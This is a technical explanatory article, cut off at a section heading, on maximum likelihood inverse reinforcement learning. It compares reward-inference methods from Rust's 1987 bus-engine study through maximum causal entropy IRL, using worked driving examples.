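# Maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning with nonlinear rewards and multiple experts

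## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function an agent pursues from records of its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, and the agent acts to collect a high total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that scores well on it. Many reward functions are hard to write. Abbeel and Ng gave driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). A driver balances several aims, and recording a driver is much easier than specifying exactly how those aims trade off.

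Maximum likelihood IRL picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable, given a model of how rewards produce choices. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate et al., 2011) introduced an algorithm under that name. Babeş-Vroman's doctoral thesis, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014), extended the approach to more general forms of reward. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and find that they reached similar mathematics independently.

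### The driver's decision problem

The *expert* is the agent whose behaviour the researcher records. Researchers usually assume that the expert acts well, though not perfectly, as measured by its own reward function. A *demonstration*, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions the expert took in them.

Most IRL methods describe the expert's surroundings as a Markov decision process. In a highway simulator that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used, for example, a car travels among other cars on a three-lane road with an off-road strip on either side. At each step, the driver steers left, steers right or stays in lane.

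A *state* $s$ contains everything relevant to what happens next, here the driver's lane and the positions of nearby cars. An *action* $a$ is one of the three moves. The *transition function* $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. On a dry road, steering left reliably moves the car one lane over, while on ice the car sometimes continues straight. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of future rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a collision ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as one now. The last component is the reward $r(s,a)$, which an observer of the driver doesn't know.

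A *policy* $\pi(s,a)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected discounted reward from taking it and following the policy afterwards. If the driver acts optimally from the next step on, the Q-values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Suppose a collision has a reward of $-10$, driving off-road has a reward of $-1$, and everything else has a reward of 0. A stationary car blocks the lane. Staying in lane has no immediate penalty but makes a collision certain at the next step, so its Q-value is $0 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -9$. Swerving off-road has a Q-value of $-1$, so the driver swerves, although staying has the better immediate reward. An observer therefore cannot infer rewards from the actions alone and must also account for their consequences. When the reward function is known, value iteration finds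 the Q-values by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation until the values converge.

Real problems have too many states for a separate reward in each. Researchers instead describe a state, or a state and action, by a few numbers called *features*, written $\phi(s,a)$. The highway simulator has three: speed, collisions and off-road visits. A *linear reward* is a weighted sum of the features,

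$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(s,a),$$

and learning the reward then means learning the weights $\theta$. In the swerving example the weight on collisions was $-10$ and the weight on off-road visits $-1$.

A *nonlinear reward* is any other function of the features. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) includes a test with a highway driver who goes as fast as possible except near a police vehicle. With two yes-or-no features, "fast" and "police nearby", a linear reward adds the same amount $\theta_1$ for going fast whether or not police are nearby. To match the driver's behaviour, $\theta_1$ would have to be positive when police are absent and negative when they are nearby, so no linear reward in these two features fits. A third feature equal to 1 only when the driver is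 both fast and near police would make the reward linear again, but someone has to think of that feature beforehand.

### Learning a reward and learning to behave

IRL is closely related to *apprenticeship learning*. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues define the goal of IRL as finding a stand-in for the expert's reward function, and the goal of apprenticeship learning as finding a policy that performs well under the expert's reward, whatever that reward is. They treat IRL mainly as a means to apprenticeship learning, as most earlier work did.

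A learner can drive well on the road where it observed the expert even if it infers quite the wrong reward weights. Under a linear reward, the value of a policy is $\theta^\top\mu$, where $\mu$ is the vector of discounted features the policy collects on average. A learner that matches the expert's average speed, collisions and off-road visits therefore earns the same reward as the expert for every possible $\theta$. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives the approximate version: if the two feature vectors are within distance $\epsilon$ of each other and the weight vector has length at most 1, the values differ by at most $\epsilon$.

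An alternative to inferring a reward is to copy the expert's actions directly, treating each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output. This works where the record contains many examples. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot copies actions, it may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has nothing to guide it at an intersection the expert never visited. If it has learned a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets absent from the record. Copying also becomes less accurate over time, because small errors lead the robot into states the expert never reached, where it makes larger errors.

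A change in the transitions causes a different failure. If the highway freezes, the dry-road policy of passing close to other cars leads to crashes, though the driver's dislike of crashes has not changed. Recomputing the Q-values with the same reward and the icy transitions gives a more cautious policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) makes the general argument that even a slight change in the noise of the transitions can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward as good as before. Ng and Russell, who introduced IRL as a computational problem in 2000, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

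Economists rely on the same property to predict the effects of policies with little precedent. Rawat and Rust cite a study of car ownership in Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been high and has varied little. The researchers used choices made under the high tax to estimate what car owners want, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe to be the largest published application of IRL, in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

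### Too many rewards fit

The argument for transfer assumes that the learner has found the right reward, but behaviour alone does not identify a unique reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

Vroman gives the plainest case. Let the reward be the same constant $c$ in every state. Every action then leads to the same total,

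$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma},$$

so every action is as good as every other, and any behaviour at all is optimal. Careful driving is optimal under this reward, and so is ramming every car on the road. Setting all the weights to zero has the same effect. A problem of this kind, with no unique solution, is *ill-posed*.

Even after constant rewards are excluded, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, one reward might give a penalty of 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving the road, while another gives 1 for a collision and 10 for leaving the road. In traffic so light that the driver always has a free lane, both rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour, which avoids both events. In dense traffic, where the only way to avoid a collision is to leave the road, the first driver swerves onto the verge and the second hits the car ahead. Lazzati and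 Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that rewards that explain the same demonstrations can produce different policies in a new environment. The ambiguity therefore matters in practice when someone wants to transfer an inferred reward to a new environment, which was the original motivation for IRL.

Every IRL method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Some methods pick a reward under which the expert outperforms other policies by a wide margin. The maximum likelihood rule instead starts from a model of how experts make mistakes.

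### The Boltzmann policy and the likelihood

If experts always took the best action, one slip in a recording would rule out the true reward. The usual remedy is the *Boltzmann policy*, which makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

$$\pi_\theta(s,a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the *inverse temperature*. At $\beta = 0$ the expert chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert comes closer to always choosing the best action. For a given positive $\beta$, a mistake is rarer the further its Q-value falls below that of the best action. A driver with $\beta = 0.5$, choosing between the swerve worth $-1$ and the collision worth $-9$, swerves about 98 per cent of the time. If the two Q-values were only 1 apart, the driver would take the better action 62 per cent of the time.

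Vroman uses this formula to allow for slight errors by the expert or noise in the recording. Econometricians, as Rawat and Rust explain, instead assume that the person chooses optimally but sees things the observer does not, so a deliberate choice looks random to the observer. For example, a driver who brakes for no visible reason may have heard a siren. The Boltzmann policy is an assumption, one of three common models of the expert that Lazzati and Metelli list. The other two assume that the expert is exactly optimal, or is optimal for a reward that includes a bonus for varied behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the Boltzmann form as the standard model.

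A guess at the weights now yields a probability for the data. The guess gives a reward, the reward gives Q-values, the Q-values give a Boltzmann policy, and the policy gives each recorded action a probability. The product of those probabilities is the *likelihood* of the weights. Its logarithm is easier to handle, and for trajectories $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ it is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{(s,a)\in \xi_i} \log \pi_\theta(s,a).$$

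The maximum likelihood estimate is the $\theta$ that maximizes $L$. The full probability of a trajectory also includes the probability that each action leads to the next state. These factors do not depend on $\theta$, so including them would add a constant to $L$ without changing which $\theta$ maximizes it. The transitions still matter because the Q-values depend on them, so an observer who is wrong about the transitions can infer the wrong reward.

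### One decision, one weight

The smallest possible case needs no planning. A driver comes up behind a slow car and either changes lane (action $a$) or stays behind it (action $b$), and the episode ends there. The single feature is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. With no future to consider, the Q-values equal the rewards: $Q(a) = \theta$ and $Q(b) = 0$. Setting $\beta = 1$, the probability of changing lane is

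$$p = \frac{e^\theta}{e^\theta + 1}.$$

Suppose the driver changes lane on three occasions out of four. The log likelihood is $3\log p + \log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $3 - 4p$. The likelihood is highest where this slope is zero, which happens when the predicted frequency $p$ equals the observed frequency, $3/4$. Then $e^\theta = 3$, so the best weight is $\theta = \ln 3$, about 1.10.

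If the driver changes lane all four times, the log likelihood is $4\log p$, with slope $4(1-p)$. That slope is positive for every finite $\theta$, so a larger weight always fits better and no maximum exists. The table gives the likelihood of each record, with its choices in the order they happened.

| Weight θ | Probability of changing lane | Likelihood, 3 changes in 4 | Likelihood, 4 changes in 4 |
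|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 1.10 | 0.750 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.081 | 0.602 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.973 |

The constant reward in the top row was consistent with any behaviour under exact optimality. Under the Boltzmann policy, it gives each of the two choices probability 1/2, so its likelihood is lower than that of any moderate positive weight. The likelihood therefore rules out this useless answer, but it cannot rule out all of them, since adding the same constant to both rewards leaves $p$ unchanged.

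The weights can also grow without limit when there are many decisions. Doubling all the weights of a linear reward doubles every optimal Q-value, so if some reward makes each recorded action strictly the best one available, scaling that reward up always raises the likelihood. Flawless demonstrations therefore determine at most the direction of the weights, so something else has to determine their size.

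One option is a bound, such as requiring the weight vector to have length at most 1, which here gives $\theta = 1$. Another is a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. With a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, the best weight for four lane changes out of four is about 1.04. The third is to stop early. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that increases the likelihood, and run it for a fixed number of rounds. With a step size of 1 and a start at zero, the weight in this example goes to 2.00, then 2.48, then 2.79, and reaches about 6 after a hundred rounds. The data are the same in every round, so the final weight depends on when the researcher stops.

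The inverse temperature adds to the difficulty. Only the product $\beta\theta$ enters the probability, so an observer cannot tell a steady driver with mild preferences from an erratic one with strong preferences. For example, with $\beta = 0.5$ the driver who changes lane three times in four gets a weight of 2.20 instead of 1.10.

### Scoring a learned reward

Since rewards of different sizes can produce identical behaviour, the distance between a learned reward and the true one is a poor measure of error. Arora and Doshi also reject counting the states in which two policies differ, because one wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the task. They recommend comparing the total reward each policy obtains.

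Levine and colleagues use a score of this kind, the *expected value difference*. They find the best policy $\hat\pi$ for the learned reward, work out how much *true* reward it collects, and subtract that from what the true policy $\pi^*$ collects:

$$\text{EVD} = V^{\pi^*}_{r^*} - V^{\hat\pi}_{r^*},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{r^*}$ is the expected discounted sum of the true reward $r^*$ under policy $\pi$. Return to the driver who minds collisions at 10 and the verge at 1, and suppose the learner has the two weights the wrong way round. In light traffic the expected value difference is zero. In dense traffic, an unavoidable choice between the two costs the learner 9. A perfect score on the training road can thus conceal a badly wrong reward, and Levine and colleagues accordingly compute the score on four further random environments as well.

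Both terms of the formula contain $r^*$, so computing it requires knowing the true reward. Nobody knows the true reward for real drivers, which is why IRL is used. Experimenters therefore invent a reward, generate demonstrations from it and hide it from the algorithm. Even the human demonstrations in the highway study came from people imitating a driving policy that the researchers had specified. When the recordings show people pursuing their own goals, researchers can still check how many of the recorded actions the learned policy reproduces, but, as Arora and Doshi noted, this check counts a trivial mismatch the same as a fatal one.

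## Earlier methods, 1987 to 2010

Economists were estimating rewards from real decisions by maximum likelihood a decade before computer scientists named the problem. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher either kept or replaced each bus's engine. Rust had about ten years of mileage readings and replacement dates for 104 buses. He used them to infer the costs behind Zurcher's decisions, which he called solving the "inverse" problem. Engineers usually do the reverse, computing the best replacement schedule from known costs.

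### Harold Zurcher's engines

The state is the mileage $x$ since the last engine replacement. Keeping the engine has a running cost $c(x)$ that rises with mileage, and replacing it has a fixed cost and returns $x$ to zero. Running costs include the goodwill a company loses when a bus breaks down. Rust had to infer this loss because it isn't recorded in any accounts.

Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300. If mileage were all that mattered, the best rule would be to replace every engine at the same threshold, but such a rule gives these records a probability of zero. Rust thought it inconsistent to add random errors to the rule, because Zurcher would then plan perfectly and also depart from the plan at random. Rust instead assumed that Zurcher saw things that were not in the records. Each action's reward includes an extra term $\varepsilon(a)$, called a *shock*, which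 Zurcher observes before he chooses. For example, a failed component lowers the reward for keeping the engine, and a full workshop lowers the reward for replacing it. Zurcher always takes the best action given the shocks.

Rust assumed that new shocks are drawn each month from an extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The choice probabilities then take a simple form that economists call the *logit*. This is the Boltzmann policy with $\beta = 1$, except that the Q-values now include the benefit of responding to future shocks. Rust estimated the cost parameters with two nested loops. The inner loop solves for the Q-values implied by the current parameters, and the outer loop adjusts the parameters to raise the likelihood. With mileage divided into 90 bands, evaluating the likelihood once on about 16,000 monthly observations took four minutes on an IBM PC.

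Rust estimated the replacement cost at 9.76, in units set by the spread of the shocks. The choices alone do not determine its value in dollars, for the same reason that they do not determine $\beta$ and $\theta$ separately. Zurcher's own figures put the average cost of a replacement at $8,062, so one unit was worth about $826.

Rust's model fit Zurcher's real decisions well but left some doubt about how running costs rose and how far ahead Zurcher looked. Rust tried linear, square-root, cubic and hyperbolic running costs, and with 8,156 observations his statistical test rejected none of them. He also compared a far-sighted Zurcher ($\gamma = 0.9999$) with one who ignored the future ($\gamma = 0$). The short-sighted version needs running costs that rise 27 times as steeply. The record for all the buses together is about 600 times as probable under the far-sighted version, but the record for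 the 1975 buses alone is only 6.5 times as probable. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved discrepancies in the data processing and obtained essentially the same p-values.

### Linear programs for an expert who makes no mistakes

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the problem to machine learning. The three-page abstract only sketches a likelihood method, and the algorithms that Ng and Russell published two years later do not model the probability of error.

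Their basic version assumes that the observer knows the expert's action in every state, that these actions are exactly optimal, and that the reward $R$ depends only on the state. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and $P_a$ the matrix when the agent takes action $a$ everywhere. The values of the states under the expert's policy are $V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}R$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for optimality: the immediate reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the expert's action is best exactly when it leads to next states that are worth at least as much on average. For every action $a$ and every state,

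$$(P - P_a)(I - \gamma P)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

These inequalities are linear in $R$, and $R = 0$ satisfies all of them. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that makes the expert's action beat the next-best action by the largest total margin, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient explains. The size of each reward also needs a cap, because doubling $R$ doubles the margin. Maximising a linear objective under linear constraints is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly. Ng and Russell also gave versions for rewards built from features and for experts known only through sampled trajectories.

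In the earlier example, a driver behind a slow car either changes lane or stays put. Here the only unknown is the reward $R$ for reaching the open lane one step later, which is capped at 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the driver always changes lane, the margin is $0.9R$ and the objective is $(0.9 - \lambda)R$. The program returns $R = 1$ if the penalty $\lambda$ is below 0.9 and $R = 0$ if it is above, so the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ determines the answer. If the driver changes lane only three times in four, the behaviour is optimal only if both actions are equally good. This forces $R = 0$, so the recovered reward shows no preference for the open lane even though the driver usually moves to it.

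Ratliff and colleagues later required the expert's behaviour to outscore alternatives by a wider margin the more they differed from it. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues objected to all margin methods because these methods treat the demonstration as clearly the best under one reward, while real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something the expert cared about.

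### Matching features without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng set the easier goal of matching the expert's average features, which is enough for imitation when the reward is linear. Their *projection method* starts from any policy and records its average discounted features $\bar\mu$. Each iteration sets the weights to $\theta = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, where $\mu_E$ is the expert's average, so that features the learner collects too rarely get positive weights. It then finds the best policy under those weights, computes that policy's features $\mu$, and moves $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$. The method stops when $\bar\mu$ is close to $\mu_E$.

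A driver who changes lane three times in four has $\mu_E = 0.75$ if the only feature counts lane changes. Starting from "always stay", with $\mu = 0$, the method sets $\theta = 0.75$ and finds that "always change" is best, with $\mu = 1$. Since 0.75 lies between 0 and 1, a mixture of the two policies immediately matches the expert. Before setting out, the learner picks "always change" with probability 3/4 and "always stay" with probability 1/4. This reproduces the expert's average, including mistakes, but the final weight is zero. Arora and Doshi note that matching features in this way may not yield an accurate reward. An advantage of the method is that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features and not on the number of states.

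Syed and Schapire's *MWAL* (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning) treats the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy $\pi$, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look worst beside the expert:

$$\max_\pi \min_w \; w^\top(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E),$$

where the weights $w$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The researcher must therefore know in advance whether each feature is good or bad, and code it so that more is better, for instance by counting steps *without* a collision. In each round, the opponent multiplies up the weights of the features on which the learner trails the expert, and the learner answers with the best policy for the new weights. The final output is a mixture of the policies from all rounds.

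Copying the expert guarantees the learner a score of zero in this game, so the best policy scores at least zero. Its reward is therefore at least as high as the expert's for every allowed set of weights, and can be higher. For example, if lane changes are the only feature and are known to be good, "always change" scores $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. MWAL corrects the driver's lapses, which the projection method copied, but only because the researcher supplied the sign of the weight.

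*LPAL* solves the same game with a single linear program. Its unknowns are the *occupancy measure* $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. The opponent's best reply is always to put all the weight on the feature where the learner is furthest behind, so the program maximises the smallest lead $B$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{B,\;x\ge 0}\quad & B \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a) - \mu_{E,i} \ge B \quad \text{for every feature } i,\\
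& \sum_{a} x(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,T(s,a,s') \quad \text{for every state } s'.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line, in which $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, requires visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the transitions into it. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in that state. LPAL therefore returns a single policy instead of a mixture, and it does not estimate the expert's reward.

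### Fitting the probability of each action

Neu and Szepesvári's *policy matching* (2007) goes back to learning a reward, but judges it by the actions it predicts. It adjusts $\theta$ by gradient descent to reduce

$$J(\theta) = \sum_s \hat\rho(s)\sum_a \big(\pi_\theta(s,a) - \hat\pi_E(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat\rho(s)$ is how often the expert visited state $s$ and $\hat\pi_E(s,a)$ is how often the expert took action $a$ there. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a Boltzmann policy, which changes smoothly with the weights. A policy that always took the best action would jump from one action to another, leaving gradient descent nothing to follow.

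For the single lane-change decision, policy matching and maximum likelihood both set the predicted frequency to 3/4, so $\theta = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. They can differ when one set of weights cannot fit every state. If the expert's only recorded action in some state has a predicted probability of 0.001, it lowers the log likelihood by 6.9, and this reduction grows without limit as the probability shrinks. In policy matching, the squared difference for a state cannot exceed 2. A few bizarre actions therefore affect a maximum likelihood estimate more than a policy matching estimate. Arora and Doshi point out that the weakness of policy matching is its sensitivity to states missing from the record.

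*Bayesian IRL*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in the same year, uses the product of Boltzmann probabilities itself. It combines this likelihood with a prior $P(\theta)$ to get a probability for every candidate reward:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{(s,a)} \pi_\theta(s,a).$$

No formula gives this distribution in general, so the method samples from it. It starts from some reward and repeatedly proposes a small random change, accepting any change that raises the probability and only some of those that lower it. The rewards it visits form a sample from the distribution.

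Bayesian IRL has the advantage of measuring uncertainty about the reward. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, three lane changes in four choices leave about a 23 per cent probability that $\theta$ is negative, meaning that the driver dislikes changing lane. The maximum likelihood estimate of 1.10 does not show this uncertainty. The drawback is the amount of computation, because every proposal requires solving the decision problem again. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that researchers had shown Bayesian IRL working only in fairly simple environments.

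Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin algorithm finds the single most probable reward under a prior with a sharp peak at zero, so the linear program implicitly uses that prior. They also describe an inconsistency in the method's model of the expert, because the Q-values are calculated as if every future action will be optimal, while the Boltzmann policy allows for mistakes at every step.

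### Maximum entropy over whole trajectories

The mismatch affects predictions. Suppose three routes to a destination have the same total reward. One begins with a left turn, and the other two begin with a right turn and split later. The best total after either turn is the same, so a Boltzmann policy with ordinary Q-values takes the left-hand route with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4, even though all three are equally good.

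Ziebart and colleagues (2008) avoided this by assigning probabilities to whole trajectories. Many distributions over trajectories match the expert's average features. Their *maximum entropy IRL* picks the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that is otherwise as close to uniform as possible. Write $\phi(\xi)$ for the features summed along trajectory $\xi$, and $\hat\mu$ for their average over the demonstrations. When actions have certain outcomes, the problem is

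$$\max_P \; -\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\xi P(\xi)\phi(\xi) = \hat\mu,\quad \sum_\xi P(\xi) = 1.$$

To solve it, attach a multiplier $\theta_i$ to each feature constraint and a multiplier $\kappa$ to the last one, then set the derivative with respect to each $P(\xi)$ to zero:

$$-\log P(\xi) - 1 + \theta^\top\phi(\xi) + \kappa = 0.$$

Rearranging gives the exponential form

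$$P_\theta(\xi) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top\phi(\xi)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\theta^\top\phi(\xi')}.$$

The multipliers now serve as reward weights, and $\theta^\top\phi(\xi)$ is the total reward of the trajectory. Trajectories with equal rewards have equal probabilities, so each of the three routes has probability 1/3. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) still uses this form to model experts with different preferences.

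It remains to find $\theta$. The average log likelihood of the demonstrations is $\theta^\top\hat\mu - \log Z(\theta)$. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the average features under the model, so

$$\nabla_\theta L = \hat\mu - \sum_\xi P_\theta(\xi)\,\phi(\xi),$$

or demonstrated features minus expected features. If the expert visits the off-road strip less often than the model predicts, the gradient lowers the weight on off-road visits. At the maximum the two averages are equal, which was the original constraint. The function has no false peaks where gradient ascent could get stuck. For the lane change, the gradient is $3/4 - p$, and the answer is again $\ln 3$.

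The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so computing $Z$ by listing them is impractical. Instead, a backward pass through the time steps computes the action probabilities, and a forward pass from the starting state computes the expected number of visits to each state under the model. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh. On a road network, a turn nearly always leads where the driver intends, which suits the exponential form.

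### When outcomes are random

The obvious extension to random transitions, which multiplies $e^{\theta^\top\phi(\xi)}$ by the probabilities of the transitions along the trajectory, is flawed. Gleave and Toyer explain that it gives a high probability to a trajectory with a high enough reward, even if the trajectory depends on luck. In effect, the model assumes that an agent can choose the outcomes of random transitions, with a penalty subtracted from its reward equal to minus the log of their probability.

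For example, a driver can take the main road, for a total reward of 0, or a shortcut over a level crossing. The gate is open half the time, for a reward of 3, and closed half the time, for a reward of $-5$. The crossing is worth $-1$ on average, so a sensible driver usually avoids it. The trajectory formula gives these weights:

- main road: $e^0 = 1$
- crossing, gate open: $0.5\,e^{3} \approx 10.04$
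- crossing, gate closed: $0.5\,e^{-5} \approx 0.003$

The predicted probability of taking the crossing is $10.05/11.05$, or 91 per cent. The formula also implies that the gate is open on more than 99.9 per cent of those trips, although the driver doesn't control the gate. Multiplying all the rewards by a common factor doesn't help, as no factor brings the predicted probability below 49 per cent.

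Assigning a probability to each action avoids the error, because the driver chooses before seeing the gate. If the two actions have values of $-1$ and 0, the probability of choosing the first is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+1)$, or 27 per cent. The two calculations would agree if the outcomes were certain and the Q-values accounted for later random choices.

### Causal entropy and the return of the logit

Ziebart and colleagues made this correction in 2010. *Maximum causal entropy IRL* keeps the feature constraint but maximises only the randomness of the actions, each given the state in which the agent chooses it:

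$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \hat\mu,$$

where $\hat\mu$ now averages discounted features. The entropy of whole trajectories also contains the randomness of the transitions, and maximising that total favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Solving the new problem with multipliers, as before, gives

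$$Q(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

with $\pi(s,a) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. These are the ordinary equations for Q-values with the maximum over actions replaced by a "soft" maximum, which is always a little larger because it counts the value of having alternatives. In the three-route example, a right turn leads to two equally good continuations and gains $\log 2$. The driver therefore turns right two times in three, and each route gets 1/3. The gradient keeps its form, demonstrated minus expected features, with the expectation now taken under $\pi$.

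The soft maximum is also what Rust's shocks produce. If each $\varepsilon(a)$ is an independent extreme value shock with mean zero and the scale that Rust used, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\big(Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)\big)\Big] = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Zurcher's expected value from next month onwards is therefore the same $V(s)$, his Q-values satisfy the same equations, and the logit gives the same policy. Because the two models give the same policy as each other for every $\theta$, they assign the same likelihood to any record of choices. Rawat and Rust call them "nearly isomorphic".

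The lane change example shows how the two readings agree. At $\theta = \ln 3$ the driver collects an average reward of $0.75 \times 1.10 \approx 0.82$, while $V = \log(3+1) \approx 1.39$. In causal entropy IRL, the remaining 0.56 is a bonus for varied behaviour. In the economic model, it is the average shock attached to the action the driver picks. Given that the driver picks $a$, the expected shock is $-\log\pi(a)$, which is 0.29 for changing lanes and 1.39 for the rarer choice of staying. The shock is larger for staying because it must outweigh the reward for changing lanes. Weighted by how often the driver picks each action, the average shock is 0.56, which is the entropy of the policy. Rawat and Rust find the economic reading more natural, since it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

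The estimators coincide exactly only under certain conditions. Gleave and Toyer show that, with discounting, the feature gradient is the gradient of a likelihood that weights the action at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, whereas Rust weighted every month equally. They also point out that, when transitions are random, the equivalence is only approximate for a finite set of demonstrations.

The level crossing shows how much that can matter in a small sample. Suppose a driver takes the crossing on four trips out of ten and finds the gate open each time. The features are the number of open gates and the number of closed gates, with averages of 0.4 and 0. No policy can match these averages, because any driver who uses the crossing will sometimes find it closed, so the weights grow without limit as the algorithm tries to match them. The likelihood of the actions depends only on the four choices in ten,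 so maximizing it avoids this problem. Fitting actions directly is therefore safer when there is little data and outcomes depend on chance.

The likelihood view also has the advantage of allowing nonlinear rewards. The entropy argument produces a linear reward, because each weight is the multiplier of one feature constraint, but a likelihood can be computed for any reward function. Gleave and Toyer note that the same algorithm seems to work well in practice when the reward is nonlinear, and researchers later used this approach to train neural-network rewards.

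The table compares the methods; Babeş-Vroman and colleagues later tested several of them against their own algorithm.

| Method | Objective | Output | Transition model | Expert's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit discrete choice (1987) | Likelihood of the choices | Reward parameters | Estimated from the same records | Explained as responses to unseen shocks |
| Ng and Russell's linear program (2000) | Widest margin, minus a size penalty | Reward for each state | Required | Not allowed |
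| Projection (2004) | Smallest gap in average features | Mixture of policies | Required, or a simulator | Reproduced on average |
| MWAL (2007) and LPAL (2008) | Largest worst-case lead over the expert | Mixture of policies (MWAL) or one policy (LPAL) | Required; a simulator is enough for MWAL | Can be corrected if the sign of each feature is known |
| Policy matching (2007) | Smallest squared gap in action probabilities | Reward weights and a policy | Required | Allowed; each has a bounded effect |
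| Bayesian IRL (2007) | Probability of each reward given the data | Distribution over rewards | Required | Allowed |
| Maximum entropy (2008) | Entropy of trajectories, with features matched | Reward weights and a distribution over trajectories | Required; unreliable if outcomes are random | Allowed |
| Maximum causal entropy (2010) | Entropy of actions, with features matched | Reward weights and a policy | Required; outcomes may be random | Allowed |

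## The likelihood algorithm for a linear reward, 2011

MLIRL, a 2011 algorithm, combines parts of three earlier methods. It gives each recorded action a Boltzmann probability, as Bayesian IRL does. It then follows a gradient, as policy matching does, to find the single set of weights that makes the demonstrations most probable, which is also the goal of maximum entropy IRL. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, who introduced the algorithm, called it "quite simple and natural" and had not seen anyone describe it explicitly.

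Similar methods already existed. Rust's estimator for bus engines maximizes the same kind of likelihood, and in 2009 Lopes, Melo and Montesano followed the gradient of a Boltzmann likelihood with a separate reward for every state. Vroman points out that separate rewards stay inaccurate in states the expert never visited. Using weights on features reduces this problem, because what the algorithm learns in one state applies to every state with the same features.

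### One iteration

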